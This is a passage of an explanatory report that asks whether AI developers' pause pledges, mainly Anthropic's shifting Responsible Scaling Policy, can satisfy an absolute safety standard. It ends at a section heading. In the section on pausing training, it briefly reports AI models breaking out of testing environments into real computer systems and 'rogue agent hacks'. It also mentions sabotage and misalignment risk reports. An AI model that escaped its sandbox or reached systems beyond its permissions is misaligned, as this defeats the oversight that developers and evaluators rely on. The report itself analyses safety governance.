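# Can pledges to pause AI development satisfy an absolute safety standard?

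## What an absolute standard asks and what a pause pledge promises

A pause pledge is a promise by an AI developer to stop or slow part of its work if a stated condition is met. The pledges that matter most come from frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of their critics think nobody should build a technology this dangerous until someone can show that it is safe, and don't accept "our rivals are worse" as a reply. Whether a pause pledge could satisfy these critics depends on what they demand and what the company has promised, and people often misread both.

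A dispute in June 2026 involved Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. This would require a way to check that every developer had really stopped. If one existed, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) described the company as "urging an industrywide pause in AI development".

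The campaign group ControlAI, which wants an international ban on superintelligence, rejected this in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*. The group pointed to a CNN interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Clark whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow or pause. Clark replied, "We're going to keep building it." A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the article noted that Clark went on to compare AI development to a car with a gas pedal and no brake pedal, and to say that "surely at some point in the future we might want that option".

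Other critics were divided. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that called for a pause in 2023, wrote in the institute's June 2026 *Statement* that the companies' new interest in slowing down "should give everyone hope". The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted in Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*, thought Anthropic was promoting "an option they don't actually plan to take".

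Marcus doubts Anthropic's sincerity, but most of this disagreement would remain even if everyone believed the company. Anthropic was building frontier models and expected to stop if everyone else did. Some people see that as responsible and others as an admission of guilt because they judge the company by different standards.

### Relative and absolute standards

A relative standard judges a developer against its rivals. The developer passes if it is more careful than they are, or if it leaves the world safer than it would be if it dropped out and they carried on. An absolute standard is a fixed requirement that a developer must meet whatever its rivals do.

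Anthropic has made the relative argument in its safety policy. According to Futurism, the company wrote that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, "that could result in a world that is less safe", because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *When AI builds itself* spelled out the reasoning. A lab should stop if catastrophe is nearly certain, since stopping can't make things worse, and it should race if the risk is zero. In between, a lab that is better than its rivals at alignment (getting AI models to pursue what people intend) lowers the total risk by staying ahead, as long as that advantage outweighs the extra speed its racing adds to the whole industry.

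Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless rival leads and 10% if the careful lab leads, but that the careful lab's participation speeds everyone up enough to add 3 percentage points. The risk is then 13% if the careful lab races and 20% if it drops out, so under the relative standard it should race.

Someone who holds an absolute standard can accept that arithmetic and still call 13% an outrageous risk to impose on people. Another commenter in the same thread made roughly this argument, saying that a company "can't justify that by pointing to other 'bad actors'" because by then it has become one.

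The relative argument depends on the lab's own opinion of how much better it is than its rivals, and a lab is likely to overestimate its advantage. The commenter who laid out the argument also suspected that money and power had shifted the thinking at Anthropic. But under the absolute standard, a company can fail for a choice that makes the world safer. If the invented numbers above were true, a careful lab that obeyed the standard would quit, and the risk would rise by 7 points. Defenders of the standard have to say either that the numbers are wrong or that a company has no right to gamble with some things, however good its odds look next to its competitors'.

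### Three versions of the absolute standard

"Fixed requirement" leaves open what the requirement is, and critics who agree in rejecting comparisons with rivals still ask for quite different things.

One version is a limit on risk, which requires a developer to show that the risk from its work is below a fixed level. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, comes close to this position. In a written statement to the US Senate, he put the onus on developers "to demonstrate rigorously to regulators" that their systems are safe. In testimony quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he put the extinction risk that humanity would accept as reasonable at closer to 1 in 100 million per year, and said that nothing in the estimates from AI company chiefs and other experts suggests the real figure is anywhere near that.

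With about 8 billion people alive, Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million per year means an expected 80 deaths annually. It is a hundred times stricter than the one-in-a-million annual risk of a nuclear meltdown that he offers as a comparison, as Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*. A developer that could prove a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 would still miss the limit by a factor of 10,000, even if every rival's risk were a thousand times higher.

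The risk-limit version lets a developer build once it has the proof. Under the stricter no-building version, a developer fails if it does frontier development while nobody knows how to make it safe, whatever extra precautions it takes. The best-known text near this position is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, which defines superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 71,000 people have signed it, including Russell and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

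The signers ask for less than a full no-building rule, though. They want to prohibit superintelligence, and most AI development isn't an immediate attempt to build it. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a commentary from the time, interprets the demand as covering actions with a substantial chance of being the "proximate cause" of superintelligence. On that reading, a developer could train an ordinary next model without breaking the rule. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a January 2026 essay from Imagining the Digital Future, calls for an international ban on "the development of more powerful AI systems", on the grounds that other measures would not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. That ban would cover the ordinary next model. The practical difference between the two rules depends on how sure anyone can be, before training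 a model, that it won't lead directly to superintelligence.

Under the duty-to-seek-a-halt version, a developer meets the standard only if it is doing all it can to bring about a halt by all developers. This version is harder to find written down as a rule and mostly appears as a complaint, as in ControlAI's article. The article's central charge is that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI called for a slowdown and that companies "will not lead" one, which is a criticism only if leading one is their job. In the LessWrong discussion of the article, a commenter described the underlying demand as one that companies declare support for a pause as soon as possible, and objected to it. The commenter argued that someone who expects AI to go well with sensible precautions will want the ability to pause but will not want to use it today, because an immediate pause would be an "opportunity cost catastrophe".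 The commenter allowed that the demand makes sense to anyone who thinks a pause may no longer work by the time clear warning signs arrive.

The phrase "all it can" also needs a limit. In June, Anthropic promised to research ways of verifying a pause, to convene other companies and policymakers, and to publish the results. That is something, but it is clearly less than campaigning for a treaty, which is less than spending the company's fortune on one.

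These versions can give opposite verdicts on the same company. A developer that shut down all its training and then lobbied against a treaty would pass the no-building test but fail the duty to seek a halt. One that trained at full speed while spending all its spare money on promoting a treaty would fail the no-building test but might meet that duty. So when critics say that a company falls short of an absolute standard, as the signers of *The MisAnthropic Statement* did when they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", it helps to know which version they mean.

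### The parts of a pledge

Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A pledge should also specify exactly what stops, what releases the company from its promise, and what happens if the company breaks it.

Suppose a developer named Corvid Labs publishes a promise that sounds fairly strict: "If one of our models passes our test for doing a month of AI research without human help, we will stop training it until we can show that our safeguards contain it, unless a rival has already released an equally capable model."

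Corvid promises to stop training when a model passes the test, so the promise depends entirely on that test, which Corvid wrote. If Corvid runs the test only when training ends, the model may have had the ability for weeks, and there is no training left to stop. A month of research is also hard to grade, and two competent people could disagree about whether the same output passed.

The pledge names no judge, so Corvid itself decides whether the trigger has been met, and its income depends on the model. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) raised this problem about the industry as a whole, asking whether AI companies should "be permitted to police and regulate" themselves at all. One partial remedy is embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with roughly an employee's access inside the company. Anthropic committed to hosting some in September 2026. They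 can find out whether a trigger has been met and report it, but a pledge would still have to specify whether their finding binds the company.

The pledge only requires Corvid to stop training "it", the one model that passed. Corvid can start training a sibling model the next day, and can still use the first model internally or sell it.

Training resumes when Corvid "can show" that its safeguards work, but the pledge doesn't specify to whom or with what evidence. A company could instead set an end date, which is easy to check, but the pause would then end whether or not anyone had learned anything. The *Statement on Superintelligence* sets a much harder test for resuming, because it requires a scientific consensus and public support, which no company controls, and its prohibition might never be lifted.

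Corvid's pledge applies "unless a rival has already released a model as capable". This exception adds a relative standard to a pledge that otherwise looks absolute. Corvid can also rewrite the policy, since it wrote it, though the pledge doesn't mention this.

There is also no penalty for breach. A LessWrong commenter on Anthropic's essay suggested that Anthropic could create one by announcing that anyone who paid it $100 billion within a week would get standing to sue if it breached or changed its safety policy in the next five years. Nobody expects a taker at that price, but the design is clever because it gives an outsider a legal claim and treats changing the promise as breaking it, which removes the option to revise that Corvid left open.

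Anthropic's sentence from June is much less detailed than Corvid's pledge. Its trigger is that other developers verifiably stop. It leaves open whether Anthropic would then pause or only slow down, and the words "we expect" leave it free to do neither. The sentence also names no judge, sets no test for resuming and includes no penalty. Favaro and Clark didn't present it as a finished commitment, and they listed several of the missing pieces.

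### Pausing training, internal use or release

Of the six parts, headlines are most misleading about what stops. In this report, "pause" means stopping a named activity for a time or until some test is met, and the activity can be almost anything. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations, meaning tests of their models, after models broke out of their testing environments and got into real computer systems. In September, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported a halt that extended to training, but only to some of it.

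Most pledges concern training, internal use, or release. A company that pauses training doesn't create a more capable model. A company that pauses internal use may create the model but keeps its own staff from using it. A company that pauses release lets its staff use the model but withholds it from the public.

An AI model can speed up work on its successors without being released to the public, as Anthropic's Mythos shows. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* recounts that the company unveiled Mythos in the spring of 2026 but declined to release it publicly, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. The company was already using it internally. In March, Anthropic had polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median answer was that they got about four times as much done with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI (Anthropic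 thinks the true figure was somewhat lower).

Koch describes Russell's proof of safety as something a developer must provide before deploying a product. Read literally, that requirement would not cover training or internal use, and a risk limit that covers development has to apply before deployment.

Pacing, by contrast, means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping development. Its best-known advocate is Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

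AI could still advance quickly if developers slowed down. By Anthropic's own figures, the length of software task that AI models can reliably finish, measured by how long the task takes a person, has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. At the current rate, task length grows eightfold in a year. If developers returned to the old rate, it would still more than triple. Pacing is also harder to check than a pause, which only requires checking whether a training run is going. Checking a slowdown requires knowing how fast a company would have moved otherwise, which nobody can observe.

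### Recursive self-improvement

Most of the pledges of 2026 concern recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence, and then to Eliezer Yudkowsky's work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the 2000s and 2010s. For most of that time, the idea was a thought experiment.

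AI now does some of the work of developing AI, though how much depends on the part of the work. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In one recurring test, Anthropic gives a model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still works. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026.

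The evidence on research judgment was weaker. Anthropic selected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong path and asked models for a better next step. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. On another 127 moments, where the human had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. In June, Favaro and Clark concluded that full recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs and develops its own successor with no human help, had not arrived and might not. By September, Amodei was writing that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer.

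A model that is good at AI research has its largest effect inside the company that made it, where a pause on release doesn't apply. Holding back a release dealt with most of the risk when the concern was the public misusing a chatbot. Each model also helps produce the next one sooner, which leaves less time for testing. One response is a waiting period, a fixed time during which the company may not use a new model to make later models more capable. This pauses only one kind of internal use, and the company can continue to train and sell models in the meantime.

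The same feedback makes the two bans described earlier harder to tell apart. If an ordinary next model might be able to build its own successors, it is harder to be confident that training that model has no substantial chance of leading directly to superintelligence.

### Three kinds of pledge

Pause pledges differ most in what sets them off.

A capability-triggered pledge is a promise to pause when a model shows a dangerous ability that safeguards cannot yet contain. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy was long the leading example. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, the institute's co-director Sarah Myers West said that if the company believed its tools' capabilities had outrun its ability to control them, "they would stop building them". A developer can keep such a pledge alone, using its own tests.

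A rival-conditional pledge is a promise to pause if other developers verifiably do the same. Anthropic's sentence from June, though limited, is a pledge of this kind. A developer can make such a pledge sincerely and never have to pause, because the condition depends on what its competitors do and on a means of verification that does not yet exist.

A government-conditional pledge is a promise, or just a stated willingness, to pause if law or an international agreement requires everyone to do so. OpenAI came close to making one a few days after Anthropic's essay, in a post that Sam Altman co-wrote. As ControlAI quotes it, the post proposed an international organization that would make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". The post supports a body that could arrange a slowdown, but it doesn't clearly promise that OpenAI would comply with one.

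Real pledges mix these types. Corvid's pledge was triggered by capability, but a clause beginning with "unless" allowed a rival's release to cancel it. Anthropic's scaling policy changed in much the same way in February 2026.

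## Pledges to stop when a model becomes too dangerous

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained the AI industry's best-known pledge triggered by a model's capabilities. The company first published the policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

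### How the original policy worked

The policy was built on AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic's models of 2023 were at ASL-2. ASL-3 covered models that could, for instance, give real help to someone making a biological weapon. It required stronger protection against misuse by customers and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to specify them later.

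Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would test a model for ASL-3 abilities every three months during training. The tests were supposed to give warning while the model was still a factor of six in "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) short of the danger point. If a test gave that warning, training would stop unless the ASL-3 safeguards were ready. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a LessWrong post, quotes early wording in which the company wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when its scaling got ahead of its safety procedures.

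The early warning was the part Anthropic couldn't deliver. According to Anthropic's log of policy updates (2026), the company reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024 and found that its tests in one domain had not been designed around the sixfold margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. Version 2.0 dropped the fixed number and extended the interval between tests to six months. It also replaced tests chosen in advance with a duty to argue that a model was still far enough from the threshold. These changes were reasonable, but they made the policy depend more on the company's judgment.

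Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". This commitment is close to the risk-limit version of an absolute standard, except that Anthropic never set a numerical limit for acceptable risk.

The policy had its main practical test in May 2025. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* recounts TIME's report that Claude 4 Opus was the first model to trigger the ASL-3 protections, after evaluators found that it might help novices build bioweapons. The safeguards were ready, so the pledge did not require a pause. The same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company said that the few employees capable of stealing a model didn't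 much affect the risks in question. That may well be right, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a standard or weakening one it was about to miss.

### The Seoul commitments and the exceptions for rivals

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a shared and much vaguer version of the same idea. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. "In the extreme", each agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

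Those words contain no exception for what rivals do, so in form they set an absolute standard. But each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them. The commitments are voluntary and don't specify how long a company must hold back or what happens if it doesn't.

The companies' own frameworks made exceptions based on what rivals did. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer released a model with high-risk abilities and no comparable protections. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that the change didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and still keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework was looser. The company described certain mitigations as recommendations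 for the whole industry, and said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's policy also had an exception, which later became broader. The 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund explain that from version 2.0, the company could also loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it used this exception, Anthropic would have had to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. So by the end of 2025, a careless rival's actions could release any of the three companies from its pledge, although many readers of Anthropic's policy didn't realize this.

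### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the promise. The company explained that the old policy aimed to bring its models' "absolute risk levels to acceptable levels", whatever other developers did. It now considered this the wrong target for a single company, since "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole".

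Anthropic's announcement of the change (2026) gave three further reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. Second, government action had been slow, and politics had moved toward competitiveness and growth. Third, the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. The announcement cites a report in which the think tank RAND judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

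Anthropic could have solved that last problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so they were easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the policy's spirit. Instead, it split the policy into what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ most from its own plans when it comes to AI that can automate AI research. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a major state, could use or steal its models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The developer should also be able to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. For itself, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development that AI models check for trouble, and systematic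 tests of how its models behave. It can do all of this while continuing development. A company that treated the industry recommendations as binding would have to stop when it couldn't make the arguments they call for.

Anthropic replaced the pause with two new kinds of document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out public safety goals, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, the company assesses the danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment in its models is very unlikely, and lists ways that argument could be wrong.

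Anthropic also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks "in absolute terms", even if they add little to the risk that rivals already create. The policy therefore allows the company to report that the danger is high and that it is continuing anyway. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in that decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Such a report is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model at all when the risks are intolerable, unless "intolerable" is judged relative to the risk from rivals.

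### The promises that depend on competitors

An appendix on competitors in Version 3.0 still contains promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, which at the time meant models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

| What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
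| "Strong evidence" that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell | Yes, until it catches up |
| "Strong evidence" that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

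Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are equally advanced, and one rival is careless. Anthropic has no lead, and not all of its competitors can show that they have contained the risk, so neither duty to delay applies. Anthropic has therefore promised no delay in the ordinary race that most critics worry about.

The appendix also reverses the effect of uncertainty. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out the danger. Under the appendix, the company has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so it can continue when it is unsure. It concedes that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether a scenario applies.

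Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1, in April 2026, stated explicitly that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. By *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the appendix also said that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in cases the table doesn't cover. This language is more favorable to pausing, but Anthropic described the change as a clarification, and a company can pause without a policy that permits it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

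The changes to the AI research threshold matter more for pausing, because that threshold now defines "highly capable". Since version 3.1, it has referred to the speed of AI progress rather than the productivity of researchers. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings 3 times as much computing power and algorithms 3 times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

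Version 3.4, from July, added that a constant or slowing pace of progress would not count, even if the pace would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. The company said it wanted to detect runaway acceleration, and that progress might stay steady if other factors kept cancelling out the boost from AI. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic's policy page (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the latest on December 2.

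### Does a lone pause make the world less safe?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave TIME the short version of the company's case, which Futurism quotes: "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models." The longer version is the relative argument from its safety policy, which has several steps:

1. The risk of catastrophe depends on what all developers do.
2. If one developer paused, the others would carry on.
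3. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.
4. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.
5. So a developer should not bind itself to pause alone.

The total risk does depend on everyone, but each company's own models contribute part of it, and that part goes away when the company stops. If three developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe (the numbers are made up), the total risk is about 14.3%. If one stops, it falls to about 9.8%. The pause would increase the total risk only if the competitor's departure raised each remaining developer's risk by about half, from 5% to more than 7.4%. If the company that stops is unusually careful, with a risk of only 2%, a rise to 6% among the others would be enough. Anthropic may be right that its absence would have an effect of that size, but it needs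 to argue for this, because it doesn't follow from the fact that risk is shared.

The most plausible step in the argument is that other companies would carry on. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic and helped develop the original idea with the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can't show that its models are safe and can't convince anyone that they are dangerous. More than nine months after turning on its ASL-3 safeguards, and after running a randomized trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. Karnofsky expects that people would mostly see a lone pause in those conditions as crying wolf.

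Williams and Freund think a pause would be a credible signal that could push others to act. Neither side has much evidence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks like Anthropic's within months, but copying a document costs far less than halting a product line. Karnofsky himself allows that pausing alone to "sound the alarm" might someday be the best option, but he doesn't want Anthropic bound to it in advance.

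The claim about the weakest protections is less convincing. The fastest developers set the pace, and they need not be the most careless. If Anthropic is ahead and stops, the second-place developer takes the lead. That developer could be fairly careful, and the frontier would advance more slowly for a while. If Anthropic is behind, stopping doesn't change who leads. The claim is strongest when the next developer is reckless and close behind, which is roughly the situation the exception in version 2 covered.

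How much a company loses by pausing depends on how long the pause lasts. Because the old policy restricted more powerful models, a company could have kept selling its existing ones and studying their safety, and a pause of a few months would hardly have ended its research. Karnofsky had a much longer pause in mind. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to protect the company's model weights against state-backed hackers by then without pausing, "potentially for years", or slowing down about as much. A company that trained nothing new for years would probably lose customers, staff and influence. This step is therefore much stronger for the pause the policy might have required than for a short one.

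Even if all of this is true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was racing ahead without them, so the danger of pausing alone was a reason to use that exception when the time came. Anthropic also wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The argument against pausing alone also partly supports pausing together, which is why some researchers have proposed that developers do so after a failed safety test.

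### The trouble with judging yourself

Karnofsky's better argument for removing the promise concerns the company's own incentives more than its rivals. If crossing a threshold means a ruinous pause, the people who decide whether a model has crossed it have a strong reason to find that it hasn't. He writes that this made the company's risk assessments feel "subject to distortive pressures". Williams and Freund report the same worry, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold and so could have misled the public about the risk.

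The company's own records make this believable. Version 2 of the policy had a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but added that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only the higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

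None of this proves bad faith. But if a company can't be trusted to judge itself when the stakes are high, the obvious remedy is to let someone else judge. Anthropic instead removed most of the consequences that depended on its judgment. It did add outside review, but version 3.0 requires it only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, and the reviewers can't stop anything.

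Karnofsky also objects to rigid promises in general. He wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain", and thinks that burdensome safety rules with small benefits lead to box-ticking and backlash. He credits the old policy with real gains, especially in making Anthropic's models resistant to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around safeguards. He thinks the policy worked by giving people across the company a shared goal that would be embarrassing to miss, which doesn't require an unbreakable promise. He says explicitly that bringing about a voluntary pause was never one of his core goals.

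Karnofsky's position is coherent, but it is incompatible with an absolute standard. He rejects the view that AI developers must become dramatically safer or face near-certain disaster, so he sees modest improvements as worth having. Someone who holds the view he rejects will consider an easily achieved 20% reduction in a terrible risk inadequate.

### Broken promise or honest withdrawal

Many people had believed that Anthropic would pause. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one commenter said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and that he should hold the company accountable. Another wrote that people had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky accepted that it had been easy to get this impression and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". But he pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and that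 the idea had included exceptions from the start for cases where rivals were careless. He was also surprised at how few specifics he had seen about who promised what to whom.

The exceptions are a decent defense against the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but they don't explain why the company let people go on believing it had made a stronger commitment. The first commenter said that nobody at Anthropic had described the policy to him as conditional on other companies adopting similar ones, and that the company could have said so directly if that was the deal. A deeper complaint in the same discussion is that nobody has committed to pausing under some condition "if you can simply change the commitment any time". On this view, a pause always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea.

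Williams and Freund were critical of the change at first but came around to it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, in which case, in its own view, it would have lost its place at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why. They prefer the third option because they think a company that is honest about its constraints is better than one with commitments "that won't be followed in practice".

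They are right that withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it silently. A false promise is worse than none, since regulators and employees may rely on it. But Anthropic could have kept the promise for the dangers it could contain, or let an outside body decide when the exception applied. It could also have waited until a rival actually forced it to use the exception, and then had to say publicly that its models were no longer safe by its own standard. METR's original proposal asked companies using such an exception to tell their employees, boards and governments that "their scaling is no longer safe". By repealing the promise early, Anthropic avoided an announcement that would have been embarrassing and possibly useful.

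Williams and Freund also admit that they were less worried than others partly because they had never thought Anthropic would pause. If they were right, the change reduced safety only slightly, and the original promise had been worth less than it seemed.

Several critics concluded from Anthropic's reasoning that if competition forces a careful company to give up its safety promises, the company should demand regulation as loudly as it can. Williams and Freund think Anthropic has done less than its own reasoning suggests it should. One LessWrong commenter wanted the company to be "screaming from the rooftops", and another brought up the fortunes its leaders stood to make when it went public. A defender replied that a company helps make regulation possible by publishing risk assessments and building up outside auditors. That is true, but this approach is slow if the danger is a couple of years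 off.

### The first threshold after the repeal

The new policy was soon tested. In November 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the company's August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated from the private version of the report that progress was running at 1.97 times the baseline, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed it by then.

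On November 10, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In an earlier filing, the company had acknowledged that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened.

So Anthropic declared, on the basis of a forecast and without waiting for proof, that it had reached a threshold. Karnofsky could fairly claim this as a success, since the company might have been slower to say so if that had meant stopping for years. But the declaration didn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company said it was "evaluating the implications", and its policy's plans for this point are the security research, logging and testing described above. It would have had a duty to delay only if there was clear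 evidence that it led all its competitors, or strong evidence that they had contained the risk. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that later that month Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models. The company remained free to decide when to resume.

Outsiders can't fully check the forecast either. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its broad conclusions about risk, which no outsider could do in 2023.

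A capability-triggered pledge comes closest in form to an absolute standard. The 2023 policy covered Anthropic's own models and safeguards and, apart from its emergency exception, applied whatever OpenAI or Google did. But Anthropic wrote the thresholds, decided whether its models had crossed them, and could repeal the policy with its board's approval. It did repeal it, when keeping the promise looked likely to become burdensome. An absolute standard has to hold in exactly that situation, so someone other than the developer needs the power to enforce it.

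## A joint pause after a failed safety test, and whether competition law allows it

In September 2023, the month Anthropic first published its scaling policy, Alaga and Schuett of GovAI proposed a joint pledge in *Coordinated pausing*. Whenever one developer's model failed a test for dangerous abilities, all frontier developers would stop work on similar models. This answers Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone, which is that a careful company would hand its lead to a careless one. But an agreement among competitors to stop making their products is close to the textbook example of what American antitrust law forbids.

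### The five steps

The scheme works like this:

1. Someone tests each frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people, finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and stops training and releasing similar models.
3. The other developers hear of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
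4. The first developer isolates the model, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer, probably with an outside body overseeing the investigation.
5. Work resumes once the models reach certain safety thresholds.

During the pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models they already sell, and would stop publishing related research so that nobody else could quickly build the same thing. A developer can't withdraw a model whose weights it has published, so participants would have to stop releasing frontier models openly. Alaga and Schuett were less certain whether developers should stop the related research altogether.

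### One failed test and four developers

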